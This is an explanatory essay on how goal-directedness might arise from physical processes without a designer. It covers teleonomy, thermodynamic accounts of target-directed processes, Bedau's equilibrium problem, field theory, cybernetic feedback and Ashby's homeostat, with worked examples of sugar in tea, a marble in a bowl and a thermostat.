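# How goal-directedness could arise from physical processes without a designer

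## What it means for a physical process to have an end

Teleology means explaining a process by the end it serves, as in "The swallow flies south to escape the winter." A causal explanation of the same flight would describe day length, hormones and muscle. Biologists routinely use both kinds. But the equations of physics contain no goals, and a swallow is made entirely of physical parts, so anyone who thinks organisms really pursue ends must explain where those ends come from. One old explanation is that a designer put them there. Since the mid-twentieth century, biologists and philosophers have looked for another, and some think ordinary physical processes, combined in the right way, can come to work toward a state that none of those processes would reach alone.

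Things without goals also reach definite states. A lump of sugar left long enough in a cup of tea spreads until every sip is equally sweet. When a person lifts a box from the floor onto a shelf, that change also has a direction and a point at which it stops. Yet hardly anyone doubts that the person was trying to get the box onto the shelf, while few would say the sugar was trying to spread. The person has a mind and the sugar doesn't, but that difference doesn't help much with a bacterium. It presumably has no mind either, yet it seems more like the person than the sugar, because it spends energy all its life to keep its chemistry in a state that would otherwise decay.

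### An end that does not exist yet

A state that does not exist yet cannot push or pull on anything. When the lifter starts to raise the box, the box is still on the floor, so its future position cannot literally be why it goes up, even though that is the natural explanation. Miguel García-Valdecasas, a philosopher at the University of Navarra, and Terrence Deacon, an anthropologist at Berkeley, raise the same problem about photosynthesis in *Biological functions are causes, not effects* (2023). If chlorophyll exists for the sake of the energy it yields, then energy produced later has to explain why the chlorophyll existed earlier. Philosophers call this backward causation.

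Francis Bacon wrote in *New Organon* (1620) that the final cause, the traditional name for an end, "rather corrupts than advances the sciences", except in those concerned with human action. That exception covers the person with the box but not the bacterium. About half a century later, Spinoza was less permissive. He thought the doctrine of final causes turns nature upside down because it treats a cause as an effect. Deacon and García-Valdecasas (2023) quote both men in *A thermodynamic basis for teleological causality* and think this apparent inversion did much to discredit teleology among scientists.

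The objection rules out any account in which a future event acts on the present, but not accounts in which something that already exists makes a certain outcome more likely. The lifter's intention can help cause the box to move because it exists before the movement, unlike the box's place on the shelf.

The American philosopher Charles Sanders Peirce had a more radical reply, which Hulswit (1996) reconstructs in *Teleology*. Someone who wants an apple pie wants a pie of a certain kind, and any pie of that kind will do. An end is therefore a general type, not an event, so asking how it reaches back in time is a category mistake. This seems correct, and it removes the paradox, but it leaves most of the explanation unfinished, because a type cannot make anything happen by itself. Peirce knew this. He compared the final cause to a court and the efficient cause (the ordinary kind, in which one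 event brings about another) to the court's sheriff, and he thought the court was helpless without the sheriff. A defender of natural purposes therefore has to identify something, present from the start, that does for a bacterium what an intention does for the lifter.

### Teleonomy, and Mayr's programs

In 1958 the biologist Colin Pittendrigh proposed the word "teleonomy" for the end-directedness that biologists observe in organisms, so that they could describe it without committing themselves to final causes. A biologist following this policy would say that the sea turtle swims to the beach and lays its eggs, but not that it swims there *in order to* lay them.

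The evolutionary biologist Ernst Mayr adopted the word but wanted to restore the phrase "in order to". In *The Idea of Teleology*, Mayr (1992) defends sentences like the one about the turtle, provided their author can specify what makes them true. He also points out that the Greek *telos* has two largely unrelated meanings. It can mean a goal, as the adult is the goal of the fertilised egg, or merely an endpoint, as when a rainstorm stops. Every process under natural law eventually reaches an endpoint, so having one does not show that a process has a goal.

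Mayr had already given the two cases separate names in 1974. *Teleomatic* processes merely follow physical law. They reach their end states passively and stop when some potential runs out or something gets in the way. Mayr's examples, from a 1997 interview (*Changing ideologies*), are a stone falling from an open hand and a red-hot piece of iron cooling to room temperature. *Teleonomic* processes are directed by a program, meaning coded or prearranged information that steers a process toward an end. His main example was the genetic program in DNA. Okasha (2022) explains in *Goal Attributions in Biology* that the idea is appealing because the program, which Mayr proposes in place of an intention, exists before the process starts.

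The scheme sorts the easy cases correctly, but its criteria do less well with harder ones, and Hulswit objects to each of them. An athlete who runs flat out until exhausted also stops because a potential has run out, yet a race is not the same kind of process as the cooling of iron. Mayr counts the floor that stops the stone as an external impediment, but whether it is external depends on where one draws the edge of the system. And if a program is whatever controls a process and leads it to a given end, then the law of gravity seems to be a program. This last objection is the weakest, since it works only after Hulswit has dropped the words "coded or prearranged information" from Mayr's definition as too obscure. The objection about the edge of the system is serious and is discussed again below.

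Okasha also reports the opposite objection, from the philosopher Ernest Nagel. The knee reflex is as programmed as anything in the body, but a leg kicking when a doctor taps it does not seem to be pursuing a goal. Okasha's own worry is about the biology. Genes constantly respond to conditions inside and outside the cell, so describing the genome as a stored list of instructions that starts a process and then guides it is at best a metaphor.

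Deacon and García-Valdecasas also object that "teleonomy" lets biologists avoid the problem of teleology without solving or dissolving it. They do not think natural selection can solve the problem by itself either, because selection needs organisms that already do the work of staying alive and reproducing. They look to thermodynamics to explain how that work could have first acquired a direction.

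### The vocabulary of heat and work

*Entropy* is, roughly, a measure of how many microscopic arrangements of a system's parts amount to the same overall state. Ludwig Boltzmann's formula for it is S = k ln W, where W is the number of arrangements and k is a constant. If ten coins lie in a tray, only one arrangement is all heads, while 252 arrangements have five heads and five tails. If the coins start as all heads and the tray is shaken, they will almost certainly move toward a mixture, because there are more mixed arrangements. With a hundred coins, the chance that a shake brings back all heads is about one in 10³⁰. The second law of thermodynamics describes the same tendency in systems with far more parts. Under this law, the entropy of an isolated system, one that exchanges neither energy nor matter with anything else, does not decrease, apart from tiny fluctuations.

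*Equilibrium* is the state of maximum entropy under given conditions, with no net change or flow. Coffee that has cooled to room temperature is in equilibrium with the kitchen. Its molecules still exchange energy with the air, but the coffee gains as much energy as it loses.

In mechanics, *work* is force times distance. Raising a 10-kilogram box by 1.5 metres takes about 147 joules of work. *Free energy* is the part of a system's energy that can become work at a given temperature. For a system of fixed volume, it equals U − TS, where U is total energy, T is temperature and S is entropy. The air in an inflated tyre has almost the same energy as it would have loose in the garage at the same temperature. But because the tyre confines it, it has less entropy and so more free energy, and unlike the loose air, it could drive a small piston as it escaped.

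A *non-equilibrium steady state* also stays the same over time, but only because energy or matter keeps flowing through the system. A bath with the tap on and the plug out can stay at the same level all afternoon. Someone who saw only the level might think the water was at rest, but the level would fall if the tap were turned off. An *attractor* is a state, or a set of states, to which a system returns from a range of starting points. A playground swing ends up hanging straight down whether someone pushes it hard or gently, from the front or the back.

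A *constraint* is anything that limits the ways a process can unfold. A hose, for example, keeps water flowing along one path when it would otherwise spread in every direction. A *boundary condition* is a constraint that a process depends on but usually does not produce. Water in an ice tray freezes because a compressor keeps the air around it at minus 18 degrees, and the water does nothing to produce that cold.

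A person lifting a box does not break the second law of thermodynamics. Muscles turn only a fraction of the energy they use into lift and release the rest as heat, so the total entropy of the person, box and room increases as the box rises. In 1867, James Clerk Maxwell wondered whether a cleverer agent could avoid this increase. He imagined a tiny being, now known as Maxwell's demon, at a channel between two containers of gas. It lets fast molecules through one way and slow molecules through the other until one container is hot and the other cold. The temperature difference could then be used to do work, though no work went into creating it. Deacon and García-Valdecasas use this example because the demon is a purposeful agent working directly against the second law. Leo Szilard and, later, Rolf Landauer showed that measuring molecules, or erasing the records of past measurements, creates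 at least as much entropy as the sorting removes. This limits what a process with an end can achieve, but it does not show that such processes don't exist.

### Terminal and target-directed processes

Deacon and García-Valdecasas call a process *terminal* if it is a spontaneous change toward a maximum or minimum, set by outside conditions, that it cannot go beyond. Examples include sugar dispersing in tea, two magnets snapping together, frozen food thawing on the counter and a ball falling back to earth. The general increase of entropy is also a terminal process, with equilibrium as its terminal state. None of these processes has what they call satisfaction conditions, since reaching the state where the process stops does not count as success.

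They add that nothing does work to bring a terminal process to its end. This is false in the physicist's sense of "work", since gravity does 147 joules of work on a 10-kilogram box that falls off a shelf 1.5 metres high. The claim holds if "work" means the effort needed to make events go differently from how they would go unaided, and the rest of their argument depends on that narrower sense.

A *target-directed* process requires work and stops at a value set by conditions inside the system. The state in which it stops, or which it maintains, is its *target state*. Lifting an object off the floor, pulling two magnets apart, and putting on a coat are all target-directed in this sense, although a coat only slows the loss of body heat. In each case, a local source supplies the work, and the system ends up, at least for a while, in a different state from the one its wider surroundings would have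 produced.

Deacon and García-Valdecasas give the example of stirring sugar into a cup of tea. The dissolving of the sugar is terminal, but the stirring is target-directed, even though it only speeds up an increase in entropy that would have happened anyway. We therefore can't identify purposes simply by looking for places where entropy decreases. They say that people often work to make entropy increase faster, as when they chew food or clear brush from a stream.

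The tea example fits their definition a little awkwardly, though. They write that such actions end in nonterminal states, but stirred sugar ends in the same state that unstirred sugar would have reached by evening. The example works only if "nonterminal" describes the end of the person's action rather than the state of the sugar. The person wants sweet tea now, and stops stirring when the tea meets a standard that comes from the person and not from the sugar.

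Work against the spontaneous trend is not sufficient either. A gust of wind that lifts a leaf onto a shelf does work against gravity, but the leaf lands wherever the air happens to drop it. The definition therefore has a second part, about what fixes the stopping point, and Hulswit's objection to Mayr applies again here. If "inside" and "outside" depend on where someone draws the boundary, one can draw it around the tea, the cup and the whole kitchen, and the conditions that fix the sugar's end state will all be inside.

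The best answer available to Deacon and García-Valdecasas depends on what produces a boundary condition, not on where it is located. Even if we count the tea and the cup as one system, the tea did not make the cup. They say that a living system has to internalise its boundary conditions, meaning that some of its processes produce the boundary conditions on which others depend. These are its *internalised boundary conditions*. An experiment can settle whether one process produces what another needs, and the answer does not depend on where we draw the system's boundary. They argue that terminal processes which produce each other's boundary conditions can add up to a target-directed whole, and they offer a hypothetical virus-like particle, the autogen, as a model of one.

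Okasha doubts that there is a single thing here to explain. A tadpole becomes a frog, a salamander regrows a leg and a salmon finds its home stream by quite different means, and to understand one of these is to learn nothing about the others. People also see purpose where there is none, from early childhood on. Perhaps the only thing that unites the supposed examples of goal-directedness is that they all strike human observers as if somebody were aiming at something. Okasha does not insist on this. He thinks the category might still earn its place if its members turned out to share some inner mechanism, and his preferred candidate is an inner state that represents the goal. But the doubt is a good reason not to put a single yes-or-no question to a physical system. "Does it have a goal?" runs together several things that can come apart:

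1. *What fixes the end state?* The temperature of the room fixes the end state of the cooling iron. With the box, the shelf only limits the options, and it is the person who settles on this shelf over that one.

2. *Does anything do work against what would happen anyway?* This includes work that speeds a change up or slows it down. It also matters where the free energy comes from, and whether the system has any part in getting hold of it.

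3. *What happens after a disturbance?* Nagel took two features as marks of a goal-directed system: persistence, which is a return to course after something has knocked the system off it, and plasticity, which is arrival at the same end from different starting points or by different routes. A lifter who stumbles picks the box up again. But a swing also comes back to rest from any push, so a return by itself proves little, and one has to ask what brings it about.

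4. *Does success or failure matter to the system?* Deacon and García-Valdecasas hold that the work in a teleological process always benefits some recipient, directly or indirectly. The recipient, or *beneficiary*, need not be the thing that moves. A spoon is no better off for well-stirred tea, and the person who drinks it is. A bacterium that stops maintaining its chemistry falls apart.

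## Sugar in tea and a marble in a bowl

Sugar spreading through tea and a marble settling at the bottom of a bowl are among the simplest processes with an end state. Hardly anyone thinks either has a goal, so they are a good test of any account of goal-directedness.

### How the sugar settles

Suppose the tea contains only 100 sugar molecules, and an imaginary line divides it into equal left and right halves. Each molecule can be in either half, so there are 2¹⁰⁰, or about 1.3 × 10³⁰, possible arrangements. Only one has every molecule on the left. About 2.4 × 10²³ have 25 on the left and 75 on the right, and about 10²⁹ have an even split. By Boltzmann's formula, going from all-left to an even split raises this part of the entropy from zero to about 67 times Boltzmann's constant.

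The counting shows where the sugar will probably end up, but not how it gets there. Water molecules knock the sugar about at random. Suppose each sugar molecule has a 1% chance of crossing the line in the next second, whichever side it is on. If 80 are on the left and 20 on the right, on average 0.8 of a molecule crosses to the right and 0.2 crosses back. The net flow is to the right only because more molecules start on the left. With 50 on each side, the two flows cancel on average. No molecule has to detect where the others are, and no force pushes any of them toward the emptier side.

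With only 100 molecules, the balance keeps fluctuating. The split is exactly even about 8% of the time, but the number on the left is between 40 and 60 about 96% of the time. A teaspoon of sugar contains nearly 10²² molecules, so the typical imbalance is around one part in a hundred billion, which is too small to taste.

The cup's walls, which are the boundary condition, also affect how the sugar spreads out. If the line had two thirds of the tea to its left, 100 molecules would settle at about 67 on the left and 33 on the right.

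### How the marble settles

A 5-gram marble starts from rest at the rim of a smooth, round bowl 10 centimetres deep. Ignoring spin, its mechanical energy is E = ½mv² + mgh, where m is its mass, v its speed, g the acceleration due to gravity and h its height above the bottom. At the rim this is about 4.9 thousandths of a joule, all of it due to height. Without friction, the marble would reach the bottom at 1.4 metres per second, climb to the opposite rim and go back and forth forever.

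Friction lets the marble settle. A friction force of size f always opposes the motion, so when the marble moves at speed v, its energy E changes at the rate dE/dt = −fv. Neither f nor v can be negative, so E can't rise. If the marble starts at a height of 10 centimetres and loses a tenth of its energy on each crossing, it climbs to 9 centimetres, then to 8.1, and after 22 crossings to less than 1. It comes to rest at the bottom, where its energy is lowest.

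The lost energy becomes heat in the bowl, the marble and the air. At room temperature, this raises their entropy by about 10¹⁸k, so the number of microscopic arrangements grows by a factor of about e raised to the power 10¹⁸. The marble settles for the same reason the sugar spreads. The laws of mechanics allow the atoms of the bowl to move in unison and throw the marble back to the rim, but so few of the arrangements lead to this that nobody will ever see it.

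The sugar's entropy rises while its energy hardly changes, and the marble's energy falls while its entropy hardly changes. Free energy, F = U − TS, describes both cases, provided U includes the energy of the marble's height and motion. If the surroundings stay at temperature T and nothing outside does work on the system, a change ΔU in the system's energy gives the surroundings −ΔU of heat and changes their entropy by −ΔU/T. The second law applies to the system and its surroundings together, so ΔS − ΔU/T cannot be negative. Multiplying by −T gives ΔU − TΔS ≤ 0, and the left-hand side is the change in free energy. So free energy cannot rise, apart from tiny fluctuations, and the system settles when it reaches a minimum. This need not be the lowest minimum, since a marble can get stuck in a dent halfway down.

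The drop in free energy is also the most work the system could do on something else as it settles. With a thread and a pulley, the descending marble could lift a one-gram paper clip by up to half a metre. Sugar behind a membrane that lets only water through can push up a column of liquid. Settling can therefore supply work and doesn't require any, but returning the marble to the rim takes work.

Gravity does work on the marble as it rolls down, but it pulls straight down everywhere, not toward the bottom of the bowl. If the bowl broke, the same pull would take the marble to the floor. Deacon and García-Valdecasas say that terminal states neither attract change nor force it to occur. These states depend on the paths that outside conditions leave open.

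### Persistence and plasticity

In the middle of the twentieth century, several theorists hoped to define goal-directedness by behaviour alone, without mentioning minds or future causes. Gerd Sommerhoff, in 1950, and later Ernest Nagel relied on plasticity and persistence, the two marks introduced above. Tugby (2024), in *The property of goal-directedness*, explains that a persistent system responds to disturbances within a certain range by making compensating changes that keep it on a path to the outcome. Alex Flint's later definition of an "optimizing system", discussed below in connection with AI agents, relies on much the same two marks.

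A standard example is the water in mammals' blood, which the philosopher Mark Bedau describes in *Goal-directed systems and the good*. The blood is about 90% water. When a mammal drinks, its kidneys remove more water, and when it sweats, its muscles release more water into the blood. Within limits, the level returns to 90% whether it has risen or fallen.

But the marble is also plastic, because it reaches the bottom from any point on the bowl. It is persistent too, because the further someone pushes it up the side, the harder gravity pulls it back. The pull along the slope is about a sixth of the marble's weight at 10 degrees up the side and half its weight at 30 degrees. The sugar is also plastic and persistent. It ends up evenly spread wherever the lump went in, and it spreads out again if someone drops in another lump.

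The tests can also be too strict. Tugby discusses the philosopher Israel Scheffler's example of a cat that crouches at a mousehole from which no mouse ever comes. The cat surely has a goal, but it never reaches it, and its crouching would look the same if it were waiting for a bird. We could instead ask what the cat *would* do if a mouse appeared, but Tugby argues that the obvious ways of making this precise either run into counterexamples or become empty. This change also wouldn't exclude the marble, which would roll to the bottom if someone removed the piece of gum holding it to the side.

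### Bedau's equilibrium problem

Bedau calls this the *equilibrium problem*. Many systems that tend toward equilibrium are persistent and plastic, but nobody thinks they have goals, so a behavioural theory needs another condition to exclude them.

Nagel would not accept that all these systems have goals, because the term would then apply to nearly every process and distinguish nothing. Bedau adds that a broken device would count as pursuing whatever wrong state it settles into. Having a goal also doesn't seem to depend on whether people care where the system ends up. Some organisms that nobody will ever discover presumably have goals, and caring deeply about a marble doesn't give it one.

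Nagel proposed that independent variables must govern a goal-directed system. Bedau tries several readings of this condition. If any two independent variables are enough, the condition excludes a simple pendulum, which only gravity governs, but admits a pendulum on a rubber band whose length varies with room temperature. If the variables must be two independent *restoring* forces, as with the kidneys and muscles in the blood system, the condition admits a pendulum with a steel bob and a magnet underneath. Requiring the two forces to be coordinated excludes the magnetic pendulum, but it also excludes the blood system, because the kidneys and muscles respond only to the blood and not to each other.

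Requiring the disturbing forces to be independent of the restoring ones would exclude every working goal-directed system, because in such systems the correction depends on the disturbance. Nagel therefore allowed the two to be linked, as long as the link comes from the system's own structure and not from the laws of nature alone. A steam engine's speed governor meets this condition, because disconnecting the governor removes the link. Bedau replies that smashing the bowl likewise removes the link between the marble's displacement and its return.

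The last repair Bedau considers is to require that the causal connection not be too simple or direct. As a counterexample, he imagines a pendulum hanging from a balloon by a rubber band, above an electromagnet that runs off a distant waterfall, with the band's length depending on the number of vehicles on the Golden Gate Bridge. The causal connections in this system are very indirect, but it still has no goal.

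*Goal Directedness, Chemical Organizations, and Cybernetic Mechanisms* suggests instead that a goal state is far from equilibrium and takes a continuing supply of energy to reach and maintain, whereas a ball at the bottom of a pit is in a natural equilibrium. This excludes the marble and the sugar, but not the earlier example of the bath with the tap on and the plug out. Deeper water drains faster, so if someone scoops out a bucketful, the level recovers. The bath is persistent, plastic and out of equilibrium, but it isn't trying to stay at that level.

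Bedau concludes that goal-directedness also requires value. He imagines a creature whose organ of balance is a marble-like object in a bowl-like one. The marble moves exactly as it would in an ordinary bowl, yet its settling now has a purpose, because it helps the creature stay upright. He argues that being part of a more complex system isn't enough to explain this, since a solar system could contain a simple equilibrium system without anything in it having a goal. Somebody or something with interests of its own must benefit. A bathtub vortex needs water to keep going, but Bedau denies that the water is *good* for it.

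I am not aware of a physical theory that settles which things have interests, and Bedau does not offer one.

His proposal also has trouble with a moth circling a light bulb. The moth seems to be pursuing something, although the circling does it no good. He wants to show that every physical condition will fail, but his argument against complexity shows only that a system can be complicated without having a goal. None of the repairs he rejects depends on what *produced* the structure that makes the system return. The marble did not make the bowl and does nothing to maintain it, and Deacon and García-Valdecasas think this is the difference that matters.

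### Field theory

Unlike Nagel, the biologist Daniel McShea and his co-author Gunnar Babcock accept that the marble is goal-directed, though only barely. They call their view *field theory*.

*An externalist teleology* (Babcock and McShea, 2021) starts with cases in which something large surrounds and guides something small. A young sunflower turns with the sun. Its internal machinery lets it bend but doesn't contain the sun's position, and in a greenhouse with a fixed light the plant stops its daily movement from east to west. A sea turtle uses the Earth's magnetic field to find its way back to the beach where it hatched. The field is present wherever a current might carry the turtle, so the turtle can correct its course (persistence) and set out from almost anywhere (plasticity).

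A *field* in this sense is any physical structure that is larger than the guided thing and contains it. It need not be continuous or the kind of field that physicists study. The skin of a balloon is a field for the gas inside, but a billiard ball is not a field for another ball it strikes, because the two are about the same size and the effect is local. McShea (2023), in *Evolutionary trends and goal directedness*, adds that a field must stay stable for a long time compared with the movements it guides. He presents all this as an empirical claim about how goal-directed systems work, not as a definition, so a single odd case does not refute it.

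Babcock and McShea say the guidance must come from outside, partly because they want to avoid Aristotle's inner natures, which they find mysterious. An external field that exists now also removes any need for a future goal to act on the present. McShea adds an engineering argument. One could build a self-driving car with every turn of the wheel programmed in advance and no signals from outside, but the smallest error would send it off course for good.

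Whether something counts as "outside" depends on what it guides. In a fruit fly embryo, cells secrete molecules that form gradients across the whole body, and these gradients guide how the cells divide and specialise. As McShea and Babcock (2024) explain in *Four false dichotomies in the study of teleology*, the gradients are outside the cells but inside the embryo.

For the marble, the field is gravity, and the bowl shapes the path. Nagel and Mayr excluded such cases because the laws of nature account for them directly. Babcock (2023), in *Teleology and function in non-living nature*, replies that this confuses having no goal with not being mysterious. If biologists discovered a law that predicted the movements of food-seeking microbes almost perfectly, the microbes would seem more mechanical, but their behaviour would be the same. This is a good reply, since a speed governor obeys the laws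 of physics too. But the reply only shows that being predictable doesn't rule out having a goal, and the marble might lack one for some other reason.

### Degrees of goal-directedness

The field theorists soften their conclusion by making goal-directedness a matter of degree. Babcock ranks things by how far they can stray from a path toward an end and still return to it. A falling rock can hardly stray at all, so it ranks lowest. The marble in the bowl ranks a little higher, a homing torpedo higher still, and a developing organism or a person much higher. Taken literally, though, this rule seems to make a marble in a stadium-sized bowl more goal-directed than one in a cereal bowl, since it can stray much further and still return.

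McShea and Babcock offer another measure, the complexity of the guided thing. They count how many levels of nested fields it contains and how many such systems run side by side. A ball has no relevant levels inside it. A dung beetle, which rolls its ball of dung in a straight line by the light of the Milky Way, has a nervous system with many levels, plus separate systems for avoiding obstacles, following smells and regulating its body. This ranking is more plausible, but it is open to the kind of counterexample Bedau used against Nagel. If the marble sits in a small bowl that can slide around inside a large one, the small bowl guides the marble while the large one guides the small bowl. This adds a level of nesting, but the marble seems no closer to having a goal.

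It is also unclear whether field theory applies to the sugar, even though it plainly applies to the marble and the two settle for the same underlying reason. McShea counts a change as goal-directed if a thermodynamic gradient drives it, but not if it arises purely from probability. Sugar spreading through tea seems to fit both descriptions. The sugar has a concentration gradient, but the gradient consists of the sugar itself, and no molecule responds to it. The cup confines the molecules without guiding them toward an even spread.

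### García-Valdecasas's objection

In *Living systems are targeted*, García-Valdecasas (2025) argues that field theory counts too many physical processes as teleological because it does not distinguish terminal from targeted change. Living systems, he says, stay away from equilibrium by using the general thermodynamic trend, and they generate some of the guidance they follow. He asks McShea and Babcock only to add this distinction, not to give up fields.

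McShea had already answered a similar complaint in 2023, that field theory makes goals too common. He concedes that the theory may have missed something, but thinks there may be less to goal-directedness than people suppose. He also thinks that because goal-directedness comes in degrees, an embryo can still rank far above a marble. He sees autonomy and agency as elaborations of the same basic arrangement, in which organisms contain fields that direct their own parts. In *Elusive but everywhere*, McShea and Babcock acknowledge that most people who study teleology would find the idea of a goal-directed rock outrageous. But they see an advantage in the idea, because it removes a supposed barrier between biology and physics. It would also mean that goal-directedness did not have to appear from nothing when life began.

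These answers deal with the complaint about numbers better than with the complaint about terminal and targeted change. The two sides disagree less about the second complaint than it may seem. Deacon and García-Valdecasas accept that what a process tends to do always depends on influences external to it, and their internalised boundary conditions are still external to the parts that depend on them. McShea and Babcock describe the same arrangement in the fruit fly, whose cells make the gradients that guide them, but they give it no special weight. Their measures of complexity count the levels of fields, whether or not the guided system helped make those fields.

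The turtle example suggests that they should also give more weight to what is inside the guided thing. McShea calls the magnetic field the only possible source of information about the goal. But he also reports that hatchlings imprint on the field around their own beach, so two turtles from different beaches can swim through the same stretch of sea and head for different places. Both use the field to navigate, but each turtle's destination depends on something inside it. By contrast, two marbles released in the same bowl roll to the same spot, and nothing inside either marble could make it settle anywhere else.

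## Thermostats, torpedoes and Ashby's homeostat

Some machines also settle into a state that depends on something inside them. Two identical houses in the same cold weather will settle at different temperatures if one thermostat is set to 20 °C and the other to 16 °C. In the 1940s, devices like these led several scientists to conclude that purpose was a respectable subject after all, and that engineers already knew how to build machines that had it.

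### Purpose as the correction of error

During the Second World War, the mathematician Norbert Wiener and the engineer Julian Bigelow tried to build a predictor for anti-aircraft guns that used tracking data to work out where a plane would be when a shell arrived. The project failed, but as Pickering recounts in *The Birth of Cybernetics*, it led Wiener to think about purposeful behaviour in terms of systems that reduce the gap between the current state of affairs and a goal.

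Rosenblueth, Wiener and Bigelow turned this thought into a definition in *Behavior, Purpose and Teleology* (1943). They proposed studying any object, living or not, through its inputs and outputs rather than its internal structure. Behaviour is active if the object supplies the energy, and passive if the energy comes straight from outside, as when someone throws a stone. Active behaviour is purposeful if we can interpret it as directed to a final condition in which the object stands in a definite relation to another object or event. Purposeful behaviour is teleological if *negative feedback* controls it, meaning that the object's error, the difference between its present state and the goal, steers what it does next.

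The standard example of a purposeful machine in "Behavior, Purpose and Teleology" is a torpedo that homes in on its target. The paper does not count a clock as purposeful, because its movement is not directed toward a final condition, even though a clockmaker built it for a purpose. A snake striking at a frog has a goal but uses no feedback during the strike, which ends before any signal from the frog could alter it.

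Feedback can make a machine miss its target if the corrections are too large. Suppose a torpedo points 10 degrees to the left of its target. If each correction removes half the error, the error falls to 5 degrees and then to 2.5. If each correction is two and a half times the error, the torpedo swings to 15 degrees on the right, then 22.5 on the left, then about 34 on the right, and it misses. Rosenblueth and his co-authors noticed a similar pattern in patients with disease of the cerebellum, whose hands swing more and more widely as they lift a glass of water to their mouths. They suggested that the cerebellum's main function is to control this kind of feedback.

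The definition doesn't require the future to act on the present, because the error exists now. It also seems to deal with Bedau's equilibrium problem, at least for the marble, which gets its energy from whoever pushed it up the side, as a thrown stone gets its energy from the thrower. But two of the three men, Rosenblueth and Wiener, later gave up this advantage. The philosopher Richard Taylor had objected to nearly everything in the paper, and their reply, *Purposeful and Non-Purposeful Behavior*, allowed some passive behaviour to be purposeful, such as the movement of a compass needle. A compass needle returns to north much as a marble returns to the bottom of a bowl, so it is hard to see how they could count the needle's movement as purposeful but not the marble's.

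### A thermostat with numbers

Many household thermostats simply switch a heater on and off. The arithmetic is easier for one that adjusts the heater's output in proportion to the error. Suppose it is 5 °C outside, and the room loses heat at a rate of *k* for every degree by which it is warmer than the street. The heater supplies 9*k* for every degree by which the room falls short of 20 °C. If T is the room's temperature and C is the heat needed to warm it by one degree, then

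C dT/dt = −k(T − 5) + 9k(20 − T).

The temperature stops changing when heat gain equals heat loss, so T − 5 = 9(20 − T), which gives T = 18.5 °C. If *k* is 100 watts per degree, the heater then supplies 1,350 watts. When the street cools to −5 °C, the same calculation gives 17.5 °C and 2,250 watts, so a ten-degree drop outside lowers the room's temperature by only one degree.

The room never reaches 20 °C, because at 20 °C the error would be zero and the heater would be off. If the heater's output per degree of error were 99 times the room's heat loss per degree of difference from outside, the room would reach 19.85 °C, but some error always remains while it is colder outside. The room is also persistent and plastic. If an open window cools it to 14.5 °C, it climbs back toward 18.5 °C once the window is shut.

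If the heater is replaced by a large hall next door at 20 °C, behind a wall that passes nine times as much heat per degree as the outside walls, the room follows the same equation and again settles at 18.5 °C. Nobody would say that this room has a goal. Heat flows through it from the hall to the street, and its temperature depends on the actual temperatures of those two places, 20 °C and 5 °C. With the thermostat, nothing needs to be at 20 °C. That number exists only as the position of a dial, and the heater has to use up free energy at a rate that depends on it. So work maintains the end state, and a value stored inside the device largely determines what that state is, since the final temperature is 90% of the dial's value plus 10% of the street's.

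### What the thermostat lacks

Deacon and García-Valdecasas agree that a thermostat's behaviour is directed toward its set point. The thermostat also seems to fit their definition of a target-directed process, because it does work and stops at a value that depends on a part of the system. But they deny that feedback explains teleology.

One reason is that an engineer designed the thermostat to hold a set temperature, and a householder chose 20 °C for comfort. The philosopher Hans Jonas similarly complained that researchers in cybernetics, the study of control that grew out of the 1943 paper, confused serving a purpose with pursuing one.

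Cyberneticists replied that a mechanism's origin is irrelevant to what it does now. Rosenblueth and Wiener imagined a car chasing a man along a road to run him down. They asked what important difference it would make to an analysis of the car's behaviour if mechanical sensors and controls, rather than a person, were driving. The 1943 paper also remarks that the ultimate model of a cat is another cat, whether born of a cat or made in a laboratory. This reply convincingly answers the complaint about designers. A bacterium that chemists assembled molecule by molecule would feed and divide like any other bacterium, and would have as much of a goal.

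The reply does not apply to two other differences, because they concern what the thermostat does now. The thermostat does not make or repair the parts that hold its set point. If the sensor corrodes and reads two degrees too high, the heater will keep the room two degrees too cold just as reliably, and none of its heat will go into repairing the sensor. A bacterium, by contrast, makes the molecules that regulate its own chemistry.

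Nothing is at stake for the thermostat, either. A cold room is bad for the people in it but doesn't threaten the thermostat's existence. García-Valdecasas and Deacon (2024), in *Origins of biological teleology*, trace value to an organism's constant risk of falling apart, which its own activity prevents. A machine that breaks down may fail at its task, but an organism that breaks down may stop existing, and processes it had been holding back begin to decompose it.

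A thermostat could have something to lose if its heating protected one of its own parts. Suppose its circuit board cracks below −20 °C, and it hangs in a cabin in the far north. The heating then protects the board, and the board makes the heating possible. But the thermostat could not make another board, so if a falling branch broke this one, the heating would stop for good. A device can therefore protect a part without being able to produce it, and Deacon and García-Valdecasas require production.

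The method Rosenblueth and his colleagues used in 1943 makes this difference easy to miss. They wrote that no qualitative difference between organisms and machines had appeared so far, but they were mostly considering how objects respond to changes in their surroundings. A difference soon appears if the inputs include damage to the object itself, since a lizard heals when scratched and a thermostat doesn't.

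### A machine that changes its own wiring

An ordinary thermostat also needs someone to connect it correctly. If an installer reverses the connection, the heater puts out more heat as the room gets warmer, and the error grows. The English psychiatrist W. Ross Ashby wanted to know how a machine could recover from such a mistake without help, because he was trying to explain learning. A kitten may walk almost into the first fire it sees, but later it settles at a comfortable distance, and its genes cannot have specified every step of that improvement.

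Asaro, in *An historical essay on cybernetics*, dates Ashby's *homeostat* to 1947. As Ashby (1952) describes it in *Design for a Brain*, the machine had four units, each with a pivoting magnet on top. Each unit sent out a current proportional to how far its magnet had turned from the centre, and this current passed through coils that turned the other three magnets. Each magnet's movement therefore changed the currents moving it. Depending on the strength and direction of the connections, the magnets either settled at the centre or swung away from it faster and faster.

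Each unit also had a stepping switch with 25 positions that could set its connections. Ashby took the connection values from a published table of random numbers, and the four switches together allowed 25⁴, or 390,625, combinations. When a magnet moved more than about 45 degrees from the centre, a relay closed and its switch stepped from one position to the next until the magnet came back. The switches therefore stopped at the first combination that kept all the magnets within this limit, though no part of the machine worked out which settings would help. Ashby called a system of this kind *ultrastable*.

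The simplest test used one unit that fed its current back into itself. Its magnet moved at a speed of roughly *ax*, where *x* is the angle from the centre and *a* is the strength of the connection. The magnet returns to the centre if *a* is negative and moves farther away if *a* is positive. Ashby reversed the connection by hand, the magnet passed its limit, and the first new setting happened to work. When he reversed it again, three settings failed before a fourth succeeded.

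With two units connected, Ashby reversed the effect of the first on the second. The machine became stable again after its switch reversed the effect of the second on the first. The two reversals cancelled out because stability required a push to come back round the loop in the opposite direction.

Ashby also tried complications he had not thought of when he built the machine. In one test he joined two magnets with a light glass fibre, so that they had to move together. This made the system unstable, and the switches moved until it settled again. When he removed the fibre, the system became unstable once more, which showed that the new settings had depended on it. He also trained the machine by pushing a third magnet past its limit whenever the second magnet moved the same way as the first. After two of these punishments, the second magnet moved the opposite way, and it kept doing so in later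 trials.

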